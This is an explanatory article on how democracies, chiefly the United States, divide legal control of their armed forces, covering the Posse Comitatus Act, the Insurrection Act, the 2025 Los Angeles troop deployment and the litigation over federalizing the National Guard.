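# Statutory division of command authority in democratic militaries

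## Who may raise, equip, command and send armed forces

Statutory division of command authority is the use of ordinary legislation to split control of a country's armed forces among several people or institutions. Command authority is the legal power to give those forces binding orders. A democracy usually gives that power to one office at the top, but its holder seldom controls everything an army needs. A legislature approves the money, and separate departments recruit and train the troops. In the United States, a governor commands the state's National Guard, a largely part-time force, until the President calls it into federal service. For some years after the Second World War, a civilian agency also held the country's nuclear bombs.

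### Seven powers under one name

"Control of the army" covers at least seven separate powers, though people speak of it as one. Someone must raise the force, by recruitment or conscription. Someone must also fund it and equip it, which means choosing and buying what it fights with. Discipline covers the rules soldiers live under and the courts that try them for breaking those rules. Holding weapons means having physical custody of them. Ordering is command in the narrow sense. Sending is deciding that a force will go to a particular place for a particular purpose, at home or abroad.

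The early United States divided these powers between Congress and the states. Under the Articles of Confederation, the agreement that bound the states together before the Constitution, Congress could decide how many soldiers it wanted and ask each state for its quota. The state legislatures then appointed the regimental officers and raised, clothed, armed and equipped the men, as Joseph Story recounted in *Commentaries on the Constitution* (1833). This system led to delays, short enlistments, and thin recruitment in states far from the fighting, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army Clause, Part 1* (2024). The Supreme Court later judged that the system's defects "nearly cost the Nation victory in the Revolutionary War".

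### How the US Constitution spreads them

The men who drafted the Constitution in 1787 wanted a national army but distrusted standing armies, meaning permanent forces kept in peacetime; British troops had stayed in the colonies after 1763 and had shot into a Boston crowd in 1770. The drafters let the national government raise armies but divided the powers over them. *The Constitution of the United States of America*, the official text printed by the Government Publishing Office in 2022, puts most of Congress's share in Article I, section 8, and the President's in Article II, section 2.

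| Power | Who holds it | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| Raising | Congress, for armies and a navy; states need its consent to keep troops in peacetime | Art. I, ss. 8 and 10 |
| Funding | Congress, with a limit of two years on any army appropriation | Art. I, ss. 8 and 9 |
| Equipping | Congress, which supports armies, maintains a navy and provides for arming the militia | Art. I, s. 8 |
| Disciplining | Congress, which makes the rules for land and naval forces; states train the militia under those rules and appoint its officers | Art. I, s. 8 |
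| Holding weapons | No clause names a keeper; Congress legislates for forts, magazines and arsenals | Art. I, s. 8 |
| Ordering | The President, as Commander in Chief | Art. II, s. 2 |
| Sending | Congress declares war and provides for calling forth the militia; no clause deals expressly with sending regular troops short of war | Art. I, s. 8 |

The militia in the table is the body of citizen soldiers organised by the states, the predecessor of today's National Guard. Congress may provide for calling it forth to execute federal law, suppress insurrections or repel invasions. The President commands it only after it is called forth. Until then, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces explains, the states' own commanders-in-chief command it. The court also explains that the President has no inherent power to organise or summon the militia, so he needs a statute first.

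Alexander Hamilton interpreted the title "Commander in Chief" narrowly. In *The Federalist 69* (1788), one of a series of newspaper essays defending the draft Constitution, he wrote that it amounted to supreme command and direction of the forces "as first General and Admiral", whereas the British king could also declare war and raise and regulate fleets and armies. The jurist St. George Tucker concluded in *Blackstone's Commentaries* (1803) that the President commands the army and navy but cannot make the rules that govern them. The President also needs the Senate's consent to appoint senior officers.

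Congress's power over the armed forces is also limited. In an opinion in *Ex parte Milligan* (1866), Chief Justice Salmon Chase wrote that Congress could pass every law essential to waging war except one that "interferes with the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2020). Nobody has settled where that exception starts. *Commander in Chief Clause*, by Ramsey and Vladeck, quotes a later justice, Robert Jackson, on the clause's "cryptic words" and the persistent controversies they had caused.

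### What a parliamentary system does instead

In a parliamentary system, ministers direct the forces and keep office only while a majority in parliament supports them. The legislature can therefore dismiss the government as well as refuse it money or consent. The English system grew out of a long dispute over who controlled the army. According to Hamilton's *The Federalist 26* (1787), Charles II kept 5,000 regular troops in peacetime on his own authority, and James II raised the number to 30,000. The Bill of Rights of 1689 then forbade the Crown to raise or keep a standing army within the kingdom in peacetime without Parliament's consent. The king kept command, but he depended on Parliament to vote money for the army each year and to pass a yearly mutiny law, which gave military discipline its legal basis.

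A newspaper critic writing as Tamony thought this dependence on annual legislation left a British king weaker than an American president, who could have army money for two years at a time. Hamilton replied that the king's command was immemorial and did not come from the mutiny law. Hamilton had the stronger argument about its origin, but Tamony was still right that in practice a commander whose money and disciplinary powers expire within the year has to keep Parliament on his side. In a parliamentary system, the legislature and the executive are seldom far apart, because the majority that votes the money is normally the one that put the ministers in office.

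### Chains of command, unlawful orders and numbered titles

A chain of command is the line of superiors through which an order passes from the top to the soldier who carries it out. US forces have two. The operational chain, used for missions, runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense to the combatant commanders, each of whom commands forces from all the services in a region or for a function. The administrative chain, used for recruiting, training, equipping, paying and disciplining, runs through the departments of the Army, Navy and Air Force. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the example of a sailor in U.S. Naval Forces Central Command, who belongs to the Navy and carries out missions under the commander of Central Command. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who heads the body of service chiefs that advises the President, may pass orders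 down the operational chain but has no command authority.

A statute that divides command leaves some orders outside a given person's power. Soldiers must obey lawful orders, but an order is unlawful if it conflicts with the Constitution or a statute, or if it exceeds the authority of whoever gave it. *FAQs on refusing illegal orders* (2025), by the Military Law Task Force, a campaigning lawyers' group, bases its advice to soldiers on that rule. In principle, then, every soldier can help enforce the division of command by refusing orders that the person giving them had no authority to issue.

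This safeguard is weak in practice. Military law presumes that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and a soldier who disobeys risks a military judge later finding that it was. According to an analysis on Lawfare, a US website on national security law, military law contains no exact definition of an unlawful order and no criminally enforceable duty to disobey one. Obedience is a defence for a soldier on trial unless he knew that the order was unlawful or, in the rule quoted by another Lawfare article, "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. This defence plainly would not cover a soldier ordered to shoot prisoners, but it probably would cover one ordered to stand guard in a city under the wrong statutory provision. Keeping to statutory limits therefore depends mostly on the lawyers and senior officials who see an order before the troops do.

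Those sections are in the US Code, which arranges the general and permanent federal statutes by subject into numbered titles. Title 10 covers the armed forces, Title 18 federal crimes, Title 32 the National Guard, and Title 50 war and national defense, including much of the law on intelligence. Congress enacted nearly everything in Title 10 under its power to make rules for the forces, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces' *Military Regulations*. Officials also use the title numbers as shorthand for a soldier's status. Guard members on Title 32 duty receive federal pay and serve under their governor, but they serve under the President when on Title 10 duty.

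### Seven ways to divide command

Legislators have found a number of places to draw the line. Most of them fall under seven heads, each with a law or an office to show it:

- By purpose: under the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, troops who may fight a foreign enemy may not, with exceptions, act as police at home.
- By level of government: the governor commands the National Guard until federalization, the call into federal service, moves it to the President's command.
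- By function: under the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, the services prepare forces and the combatant commanders use them.
- By legal authority: a secret mission abroad needs one set of approvals as a military operation under Title 10 and another as covert action, in which the government hides its role, under Title 50.
- By person: a cooling-off rule keeps a recently retired regular officer from becoming Secretary of Defense.
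- By possession: after 1946 a civilian commission had custody of nuclear weapons that only the military would use.
- By time: Britain's Armed Forces Act lapses unless Parliament renews it, with a yearly continuation order between the five-yearly Acts.

These ways of dividing authority overlap. When Germany's parliament approves a mission abroad for a fixed period, it divides the power to send troops both between institutions and over time. Some arrangements are meant to bridge a division. A dual-status commander, for example, is one officer who commands both state-controlled and federal forces through two separate chains of command.

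### Four questions, and a test on the two-year limit

To understand a law of this kind, it helps to know which power it divides, who holds each part, what allows someone to act outside their part, and who enforces it. The statute's text usually answers the first two questions. The other answers can be harder to find, as the U.S. Constitution's two-year limit on army appropriations shows.

The U.S. Constitution limits army appropriations to two years, which divides the power to fund the army between one Congress and the next. Charles Pinckney of South Carolina had proposed a one-year limit, following Parliament's annual practice. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army Clause, Part 2* (2024), a committee changed it to two years, and Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts objected that he "could not conceive a reason" for the longer term. The navy has no such limit. James Madison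 justified the difference by arguing that no government could use a fleet against its own people's liberties.

The legal basis for exceeding the two-year limit is a 1904 opinion by the Solicitor General, a senior government lawyer. He concluded that the Army could sign a contract for guns even if it might have to pay patent royalties for more than two years, because the limit covered raising and supporting armies "in the strict sense" and not the cost of arming them. In 1948 the Attorney General relied on that opinion to approve longer funding for aircraft. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army Clause, Part 3* (2024) notes that the Supreme Court has never ruled on this reading.

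In 2025 Congress appropriated $156 billion in military funding that runs for four years. Just Security's *The Constitution's Forgotten Term Limit on Military Power* (2026) estimates that this lowered the share of military funding that complies with the limit from roughly 83% to 68%. The article argues for reviving the clause, and its percentages are rough estimates that assume the 1904 opinion was wrong. Even so, the 2025 Congress has already made part of the decision that the clause reserved for the Congress elected in 2026.

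### The case for dividing, and the case against

In *The Federalist 26*, Hamilton argued that an army large enough to threaten liberty has to grow in stages, and that each stage needs money from a legislature that must vote again in public every two years. A president who wanted to misuse such an army would therefore need "a continued conspiracy for a series of time" with Congress, kept up through elections that replace some of the conspirators. Hamilton also expected the opposition party to warn the public, since it would always find army spending "a favourable topic for declamation".

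In Federalist No. 26, Hamilton considered the objection that a president who already had a large enough army could use it to govern without money from Congress. He answered that nobody could find a pretext for so large a force in peacetime, and that if a real war required one, the danger had "neither preventative nor cure". This was a fair answer in 1787, but the United States has kept a large permanent force since the Second World War. The rest of his argument now depends on Congress's recurring vote on army funding and on officers who would respect it.

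In *The Federalist 70* (1788), Hamilton argued against dividing executive power. He wrote that division slows the executive down, and that in war, where speed matters most, there was everything to fear from it. Story later made the same point about military command, writing that "unity of plan, promptitude, activity, and decision" hardly exist unless one person is in charge. Hamilton gave still more weight to the objection that divided power "tends to conceal faults, and destroy responsibility". New York's governor shared appointments with a council, and when a scandalous appointment came to light, the governor blamed the council, the council blamed his nomination, and the public could not tell who was responsible. The Pentagon's accounts have a milder version of this problem. Money for a combatant command's operations typically flows through the military departments, and the Congressional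 Research Service has found no publicly accessible way for Congress to track directly what each command spends.

Advocates of shared control tend to skip another of Hamilton's arguments, that a few people acting together are more dangerous than one man because they pool their influence and the public watches each of them less closely. The Heritage Guide to the Constitution's *Commander in Chief* makes the related argument that undivided presidential command keeps the military under civilian authority because no force can answer to anyone else. On this view, sharing command adds another person who might misuse the army.

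The two essays can be reconciled because they address different arrangements. In *The Federalist 70*, Hamilton opposed shared decisions, where two people must agree on the same order or a council can block it. In *The Federalist 26*, he defended giving separate powers to different people or bodies. His Roman evidence supports this distinction, since he thought the two consuls quarrelled less once they drew lots to decide who would govern the city and who would command in the provinces. A commander in the field loses little time because somebody else recruited and paid his troops the year before, but he loses a great deal if he has to rely on somebody else to keep finding troops during the war. Washington was in that position in 1776, when he depended on thirteen states for his men.

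## The Posse Comitatus Act: federal troops as police

The Posse Comitatus Act leaves the President in command of federal troops but, with some exceptions, forbids him to use them to make arrests or control crowds at home. That work belongs to the police, and most American police answer to states, counties and cities. The Act therefore also protects the states' power, though it doesn't mention them.

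"Posse comitatus" is Latin for the power of the county, meaning the citizens a sheriff could summon to help him catch a criminal or put down a riot. The Act is a single sentence in section 1385 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Use of Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, and Space Force*. Except in cases "expressly authorized by the Constitution or Act of Congress", anyone who "willfully uses any part of" those services "as a posse comitatus or otherwise to execute the laws" faces a fine, up to two years in prison, or both. Whoever uses the troops commits the offence, which can include the official who gave the order.

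### Reconstruction and the vote of 1878

After the Civil War, federal troops stayed in the South and enforced federal law, including the laws that let freed slaves vote. During the 1876 presidential election, they stood near polling places in Florida, South Carolina and Louisiana. The Republican, Rutherford Hayes, won narrowly after disputed results in those three states, and Southern Democrats set out to remove the troops.

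William Kimmel, a congressman from Maryland, introduced the bill in May 1878. He complained that sheriffs, marshals and tax collectors had been asking generals for soldiers and getting them. He argued that a president could appoint a compliant collector and have him call for troops until the whole army was under presidential control. The president could then provoke resistance and "in the name of order substitute his will for law". The bill was signed on 18 June 1878, according to *Notes on the Posse Comitatus Act* (Zdatny, 2026), written for Vermont's legislature.

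Judge Charles Breyer retold this history in his ruling on the Los Angeles case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Opinion Granting Injunctive Relief* (2025). He conceded that principle may not have been the Southern Democrats' main motive, since the vote on the Act was largely about whether Black Americans could vote in the South. Keeping the army out of policing leaves more power with local authorities, and in much of the South those authorities did not want Black citizens to vote.

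### Which services the Act covers

For most of its history, the Act covered fewer services than it does now. The U.S. Code's *Use of Army and Air Force as posse comitatus* (1996) named only those two services. The military applied the same rule to the Navy and Marine Corps administratively. On 27 December 2021, Congress added the Navy, the Marine Corps and the Space Force to the statute. Without that change, the Marines sent to Los Angeles in 2025 would have been bound by departmental rules but not by the criminal statute.

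The Coast Guard is still outside the Act and routinely makes arrests at sea. The Act also does not apply to National Guard members on state duty or in Title 32 status, as a 2020 briefing for the Oregon Legislature explains. A Guard soldier can therefore direct traffic or hold back a crowd for the governor. Once the President calls that soldier into federal service, the soldier can no longer do this work unless the President has another legal basis for it.

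### What counts as executing the laws

The courts' tests come from cases that followed the 1973 occupation of Wounded Knee, a village in South Dakota that American Indian activists held for about ten weeks. FBI agents and federal marshals surrounded it, and the military supplied equipment and advice. Prosecutors later charged some of those involved with obstructing officers who were lawfully doing their duty. The defendants replied that officers who relied on illegal military help were not acting lawfully, so the trial judges had to decide how much help the Act allowed, and they reached different answers.

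Courts now quote three of those answers together, as the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, did in *United States v. Dreyer* (2015). Under this combined test the military may not:

- exercise power over civilians that is "regulatory, proscriptive, or compulsory", which means directing them, forbidding them or forcing them;
- take a direct, active part in carrying out the law;
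- "pervade" the work of the civilian authorities.

Breyer thought these came down to whether soldiers enforced the law or actively helped enforce it, or whether their help was too indirect to matter. In earlier cases, courts allowed the Navy to house and transport an FBI prisoner, the Air Force to tell civilian officials about an unidentified aircraft, and a single Army investigator to join a county drug inquiry. But in *Dreyer*, the court found a violation when the Naval Criminal Investigative Service searched for people sharing child pornography and passed its findings to local police. Scale and repetition evidently matter a good deal. None of these cases involved thousands of troops on a mission ordered by the President.

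Congress wrote separate rules for military help to police in sections 271 to 284 of Title 10. The armed forces may share information with police, lend them equipment and bases, train them, and support work against drug trafficking. Section 275 requires the Secretary of Defense to issue regulations that bar service members from direct participation in searches, seizures, arrests and similar activity, unless another law authorises it. Without such authority, a soldier may teach a sheriff's deputy to use a night-vision scope but may not help the deputy search a suspect's home.

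### The Insurrection Act

The most important exception is the Insurrection Act, sections 251 to 255 of Title 10. A president who invokes it may use regular troops or the federalized Guard to enforce the law.

| Section | Trigger or rule | Must the state ask? |
|---|---|---|
| 251 | An insurrection in a state against its own government | Yes: the legislature, or the governor if it cannot meet |
| 252 | Obstruction or rebellion makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts | No |
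| 253 | Violence or conspiracy deprives people of constitutional rights that the state cannot or will not protect, or obstructs federal law | No |
| 254 | The President must issue a proclamation ordering the insurgents to disperse within a limited time | No |
| 255 | "State" includes Guam and the Virgin Islands | Not applicable |

None of the five sections requires a court or Congress to approve the decision, and none sets an end date. The Militia Act of 1792, an early predecessor, required a judge to find first that the ordinary courts could not enforce the law, but Congress later dropped that condition. In *Martin v. Mott* (1827), the Supreme Court left it to the President to decide whether an emergency existed. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), it said that federal courts could still hear claims from people injured by unlawful military activity. A court would therefore probably defer to the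 President on whether to send troops, but look more closely at what the troops did after they arrived.

Breyer wrote that the Insurrection Act has "meaningful guardrails" because it depends on a state's request, court findings, or local officials who cannot or will not act. He overstated these limits, since section 252 now depends on the President's own judgment. He also left out the second half of section 253, which covers obstruction of federal law even where the state has not failed to protect anyone's rights.

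Presidents have used the Insurrection Act both against a governor and at a governor's request. In 1957 Governor Orval Faubus of Arkansas used his National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a high school in Little Rock. President Dwight Eisenhower invoked the Act to enforce federal court orders desegregating the city's schools. He sent Army paratroopers and took the Arkansas Guard into federal service, which removed it from Faubus's command. In 1992 Governor Pete Wilson of California asked for troops during the Los Angeles riots, and President George H. W. Bush invoked the Act. Commanders there still turned down many police tasks because they mistakenly believed that the Posse Comitatus Act applied.

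### Los Angeles, 2025

President Donald Trump sent troops to Los Angeles in June 2025 without invoking the Insurrection Act, and his lawyers did not rely on it in court. He used section 12406 of Title 10, which allows a president to federalize the National Guard when he is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". Immigration raids had set off protests on 6 June. Some protesters threw concrete and bottles at federal officers, and others burned a vehicle. The evidence for the first two days included one injured federal officer, and Judge Charles Breyer found that the local police had kept control.

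Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called up about 4,000 members of the California Guard and sent about 700 Marines. They served under Task Force 51, an Army headquarters. On 7 June, the task force's deputy chief of staff, William Harrington, told a briefing that federalized Guard members would no longer be able to enforce the law because of the Posse Comitatus Act, and everyone present agreed.

The training slides listed twelve functions that the Act forbade. Trainers then told the troops orally that a "constitutional exception" allowed four of the twelve: security patrols, traffic control, crowd control and riot control. This instruction came from the top of the Department of Defense, and Hegseth put the exception in writing on 23 June. Meanwhile, an Army representative had emailed federal agencies advising them to replace "security" with "protection" in their requests for troops.

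Through mid-July, troops accompanied immigration officers on about 75% of their enforcement operations in and around the city. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also heard evidence of operations with little connection to the protests:

- On 18 June over 300 troops went to a marijuana farm in Mecca, more than 140 miles from downtown Los Angeles, to support about 200 federal agents. Nobody had identified a specific threat there.
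- On 7 July about 80 troops supported a march by federal officers across MacArthur Park. The plan described the mission as "a show of presence", and the city's police were to get two hours' notice.
- On 10 July between 100 and 120 troops helped to block traffic during a raid on a cannabis farm in Carpinteria. Without them, the agency would have had to use more of its own people and the raid would have gone more slowly.

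Breyer ruled on 2 September that this was a systematic and willful violation. The troops had exercised power over the public through traffic blocks, perimeters and shows of force, and in some operations they matched or outnumbered the agents they supported. A Marine had also handcuffed a veteran for about 25 minutes outside a federal building, but Breyer considered that incident too isolated to violate the Act. He found no unlawful policing in how troops guarded federal buildings.

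The government had argued that section 12406 was an exception to the Act. Breyer answered that, on that reading, a president in 1878 could have declared himself unable to enforce the voting laws and sent soldiers back to the polls, leaving the Act with no effect. He also noted that the military's own lists of exceptions did not include section 12406.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued its *Partial Judgment* (2025) after a full trial, so it decided the claim rather than granting temporary relief. The injunction covered only California and let the 300 troops still in Los Angeles stay. In effect, it required the government to follow its own list of twelve forbidden functions without the oral exception. According to Democracy Docket's *Judge Says Trump’s Use of Military in Los Angeles Violated Federal Law*, Breyer paused the order until 12 September.

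The government appealed, and three judges put the appeal on hold until the court had resolved related cases, in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *Order* (2026), dated 12 January. California had asked for the delay and the government did not oppose it. Bloomberg Law's *National Guard Troops in LA to Return to Newsom’s Control* (2025) reported that Governor Gavin Newsom had by then won back control of his Guard in the separate dispute over the call-up, after the Supreme Court ruled against the President over Chicago in *Trump v. Illinois*. The Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* (2026) reported that in October 2026 two of the same three judges held, over the third's dissent, that the call-up itself was unlawful. Whether the troops had acted as police is a different question, and Breyer's ruling on it is a trial court's judgment,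 which other judges may follow or ignore.

### The protective power

The "constitutional exception" in the training rested on a theory called the protective power. The Constitution requires the President to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". The government argued that this duty gives him inherent authority to protect federal property, personnel and functions, using soldiers if necessary, and that the Posse Comitatus Act does not override that authority. It argued at trial that no threat had to exist, and that troops could go along as a preventive measure even on operations the military itself rated as low-risk.

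President Millard Fillmore had claimed a similar power in 1851, when he used troops to enforce the Fugitive Slave Act. The government relied mainly on two later Supreme Court cases. *In re Neagle* (1890) shielded a deputy marshal from a state murder charge after he shot a man attacking a Supreme Court justice. The Court remarked in passing that a president could protect the mail with either soldiers or marshals. *In re Debs* (1895) arose from a rail strike that had stopped the mail across much of the West. The Court wrote that in an emergency the army was at the nation's service "to compel obedience to its laws".

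Breyer thought both cases were insufficient. Neagle was not a soldier, and the Court did not mention the Posse Comitatus Act. *Debs* was about what the federal government as a whole could do, and the Court did not review the President's decision to send troops. Both cases also came before *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Court stopped President Harry Truman from seizing steel mills on his own authority during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. One of his examples was that Congress had forbidden the President to use the army to execute general laws without express authority. Jackson was writing only for himself, but the Court has since adopted his framework, and his example closely resembles the Los Angeles case.

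The Act's requirement of "express" authorization also counts against the theory, which relies on an implied power, but less than it first appears to. The word "expressly" was a compromise between the House, whose bill had no constitutional exception, and the Senate, whose bill had a broader one. Members of Congress disagreed at the time about whether the word changed anything. If the Constitution does give the President this power exclusively, Congress could not remove it by statute.

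Breyer's argument from consequences is stronger. Many federal employees, including tax agents and workplace safety inspectors, face some risk at work. If soldiers may go wherever a federal employee might meet resistance, and may control the public there, the Act prohibits very little.

A narrower version of the theory is harder to dismiss. In 1971 William Rehnquist, then a Justice Department lawyer, concluded that troops would not be enforcing the law if they stopped protesters from blocking federal employees on their way to work. Breyer agreed, but he held that a military perimeter around a drug raid was law enforcement, even though soldiers keep a crowd away from federal employees in both cases. The best distinction is probably that the perimeter helps to carry out a search or an arrest, while clearing the way to an office does not. An appeals court could accept that distinction and still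 conclude that Breyer misclassified some of the Los Angeles operations.

### Who makes the government obey

Federal prosecutors have almost never brought a case under the Act. They work for the executive branch, which the Act restrains, and a president is unlikely to want his officials charged for carrying out his orders. Prosecutors would also have to prove that a violation was willful. Breyer held that a mistaken belief in a constitutional exception was no excuse, but that was in a civil case, and he noted that criminal enforcement was not at issue. A jury might well acquit an officer who had followed written instructions from the Secretary of Defense.

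Private citizens also have few ways to enforce the Act. It gives them no right to sue for damages. A criminal defendant can object to evidence that the military helped gather, but the judges in *Dreyer* found a violation and still declined to exclude the evidence.

The remaining way to enforce the Act is by injunction. The government argued that courts have no tradition of ordering the executive to obey a criminal statute. Breyer replied that Congress in 1878 could hardly have meant to leave enforcement entirely to the government it was trying to restrain. He let California sue because policing is traditionally a state power, but rejected its claims based on economic losses and residents' fear. If his reasoning survives, states can enforce the Act in court, though slowly. The first troops reached Los Angeles on 8 June, and the judgment came on 2 September, after most of them had left.

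Day to day, the Act depends on the military policing itself. The Congressional Research Service's *The Posse Comitatus Act and Related Matters* (2018) attributes the Act's most significant impact to compliance by the armed forces. Harrington's briefing supports this, since the officers there applied the rule before any judge had asked them to. But their compliance depended on what the department's leaders told them the law was. The troops had instructions to report violations, and there is no record that any did, but this is weak evidence that they obeyed the Act, because their trainers had told them that four of the forbidden functions were allowed.

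An officer can still object on practical grounds. Major General Scott Sherman, who commanded Task Force 51, opposed the first plan for MacArthur Park, which would have put military vehicles in the middle of the park on Father's Day. A Department of Homeland Security chief then questioned Sherman's loyalty to the country. The operation went ahead on another day, with the troops outside the park.

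## Federal or state control of the National Guard

The California National Guard members who supported immigration officers in 2025 were under an Army general's command only because the President had taken control of them from the governor. Whether he could lawfully do so depends on which of several statutes was used to put them on duty.

### Three statuses

A Guard member on duty serves in one of three legal statuses, which can look identical from the street.

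| Status | Who commands | Who pays | Does the Posse Comitatus Act apply? | Typical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State active duty | The governor | The state | No | Floods, tornadoes, riots |
| Title 32 | The governor | The federal government | No | Training, airport security after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Covid-19 response |
| Title 10 | The President | The federal government | Yes, on the usual view | War abroad, federal missions at home |

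Title 32 status is a hybrid in which Guard troops carry out a federal mission but stay in their state's chain of command, as the D.C. Circuit explained in *District of Columbia v. Trump* (2025). When Guard members enter Title 10 status, a federal statute relieves them of their state duty from the day the federal order takes effect until their federal duty ends, so the governor has no command over them during that time.

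A president who wants to use the National Guard under Title 32 needs a governor to agree to supply the troops, but the Posse Comitatus Act does not bind those troops. Under Title 10, the president does not need a governor's agreement but does need a statute that authorizes the call-up, and the Act then limits what the troops may do.

### From the militia to dual enlistment

Congress may call out the militia only to enforce the law, suppress insurrection or repel invasion. Since 1792 it has delegated this power to the President by statute, subject to conditions. This left open who decides whether those conditions are met.

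In *Martin v. Mott* (1827), a New York militiaman who had refused to report for duty in the War of 1812 argued that the President had not met the conditions for a call-up in the Militia Act of 1795. Justice Story wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court that the authority to decide whether the emergency had arisen "belongs exclusively to the President". Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting in *Trump v. Illinois* (2025), called this the most directly relevant precedent for call-ups today and pointed out that the 1795 Act covered obstruction of federal law as well as invasion. But Story was dealing with a soldier who had disobeyed a wartime order, and an army can hardly wait while each soldier disputes the emergency in court. A state that sues to get its troops back poses much less of that danger.

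The Constitution lets Congress call up the militia to enforce federal law, suppress insurrections and repel invasions. These purposes don't cover fighting in France or training in Honduras, so the Guard was poorly suited to serve as an Army reserve under the militia clauses alone. Congress solved this with dual enlistment. Since 1933, everyone who joins a state's Guard has also joined the National Guard of the United States, a reserve of the federal forces. Congress created this second membership under its power to raise armies, and the federal government uses it to order Guard members to active duty.

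In the 1980s, some governors refused to let their Guard troops train in Central America. Congress then barred governors from withholding consent to peacetime training abroad over objections to its location or purpose. Governor Rudy Perpich of Minnesota sued, and the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against him in *Perpich v. Department of Defense* (1990). The Court reasoned that Guard members lose their state status when federal active duty begins, so the state's right to train its militia does not cover their training abroad. A governor therefore has no constitutional veto where Congress has let the federal government act alone. *Perpich* did not decide what happens when a president goes further than Congress has allowed, which is what California accused Trump of doing.

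### Section 12406 and "through the governors"

Trump used section 12406 of Title 10 in Los Angeles. It lets the President call up Guard members from any state in three situations:

- a foreign nation has invaded the United States, or there is a danger that one will;
- there is a rebellion, or a danger of one, against the authority of the federal government;
- the President is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws", meaning federal laws.

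No president had used the section over a governor's objection before June 2025, according to JURIST's *Federal judge orders Trump to end California National Guard federalization*.

Section 12406 also requires the President's orders to go "through the governors". Hegseth's order went to California's adjutant general, the officer who runs the state's Guard for the governor, and Newsom complained that the order had bypassed him. Judge Breyer agreed. Fitzgerald reported in *An appeals court backs Trump's control of the California National Guard* that the Ninth Circuit thought coordinating with the adjutant general was enough, because he represents the governor.

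The phrase probably does not give governors a veto, because a governor who was himself obstructing federal law could then keep his troops by refusing to pass on the order. But the phrase adds very little if a message to the governor's subordinate is enough. A better reading would require the order to reach the governor in person, so that he could object or offer his own police before he lost command.

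In *Newsom v. Trump* (2025), the Ninth Circuit ruled on 19 June that Trump could keep control of the Guard troops while the case continued. The three judges accepted that courts could review a call-up, but they gave the President a "great level of deference", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times. That autumn, another panel relied on their decision when it let troops into Portland, Oregon. It also relied partly on government data that the Justice Department later admitted was false. Judge Jay Bybee strongly urged his colleagues to rehear the Portland case.

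### Trump v. Illinois

On 4 October 2025 Trump called 300 members of the Illinois Guard into federal service to protect federal staff and property, mainly in and around Chicago. The government federalized members of the Texas Guard the next day and sent them there too. It relied only on the third trigger, the inability to execute the laws. A district judge blocked both the call-up and the deployment. The appeals court then let the troops stay in federal service but kept the ban on deploying them. The government asked the Supreme Court to lift the judge's order.

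In the lower courts, both sides took "regular forces" to mean civilian federal officers, such as immigration agents. The district judge disagreed, and the justices asked for new briefs on the question. On 23 December, five of them concluded in an unsigned opinion that the phrase likely means the regular military.

This made the third trigger much harder to use. A president must now be unable to enforce federal law with the regular military. The U.S. Supreme Court also reasoned that this test likely applies only where the military could lawfully enforce federal law. The Posse Comitatus Act usually forbids the military to do so, so a president likely needs an exception to that Act before using this trigger to call up the Guard.

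Trump had not invoked the Insurrection Act or any other statutory exception. His lawyers relied on the protective power, as they had over Los Angeles. They also argued, as the executive branch has for decades, that guarding federal people and property is not executing the laws and so does not breach the Posse Comitatus Act. The majority replied that the same words should normally mean the same thing in related statutes. On that reading, if guarding a federal building is not executing the laws, a president who lacks the soldiers to guard it is not "unable to execute the laws".

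Justice Brett Kavanaugh voted with the majority on a narrower ground. He agreed that "regular forces" likely means the military, but would have ruled only that Trump did not appear to have made the required finding about the military, as opposed to civilian officers. He said a president would have great discretion in making that finding. Under this approach, Trump might have fixed the problem with a new memorandum. Kavanaugh also worried about the possibility of a mob gathering outside a federal courthouse in Philadelphia when the local police were outnumbered and regular troops could not get there in time. He thought that under the majority's reasoning, the President presumably could not call up the Guard under section 12406 even then.

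Alito, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, objected that the Court had decided the case on an argument that Illinois had given up. On the merits, he wrote that a president whom the law forbids to use soldiers is "unable" to use them, just as a person with a suspended licence is "unable" to drive to work. He also argued that Section 12406 is part of an Act of Congress, which is what the Posse Comitatus Act requires for an exception. Under the majority's reading, he added, Guard members could arrest migrants but could not protect the officers arresting them, although Americans have traditionally been more comfortable with soldiers as guards than as police.

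The last of these points is the most persuasive. If being legally barred counts as being "unable", as the licence example suggests, the third trigger would restrain a president very little, because the Posse Comitatus Act almost always bars him from policing with soldiers. Under the majority's reading, however, the third trigger adds little to the President's powers, because the Insurrection Act already lets him use the militia wherever it lets soldiers enforce the law.

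Alito also argued that the facts met the test if "regular forces" meant civilian officers. By early October more than 30 federal officers had been hurt around Chicago. On the day of the call-up, after two cars rammed a Border Patrol vehicle, a police dispatcher announced that no units would respond. In a footnote, Alito doubted whether the Posse Comitatus Act covers the federalized Guard, since the Act's list of services does not mention the Guard. If he is right, Title 10 status would lose its main drawback for a president who wants troops to act as police.

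Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented separately. He would have ruled for the government on the arguments the parties had preserved, and he left larger questions open, including when the Constitution lets professional soldiers enforce the law in the United States.

The decision is preliminary. The justices refused to suspend a temporary order, called most of their conclusions likely, and declined to decide whether courts may review a president's findings under section 12406. Kavanaugh nevertheless expected lower courts to treat the decision as a precedent when states ask for temporary injunctions in similar cases.

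### The Ninth Circuit's ruling on California

After the Illinois decision, the administration stopped resisting Breyer's order, and Newsom regained his troops. The administration later tried to drop its appeal, but the three judges who had sided with Trump in June 2025 refused to let it. On 23 October 2026, they ruled against him two to one. Jennifer Sung, a Biden appointee, wrote the opinion, and Eric Miller, a Trump appointee, joined it.

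The majority rejected both triggers the government relied on. On the statute's third trigger, it followed the Supreme Court in reasoning that the government could not show that the regular military was unable to execute the laws in California, because the government had identified no authority for the military to do so.

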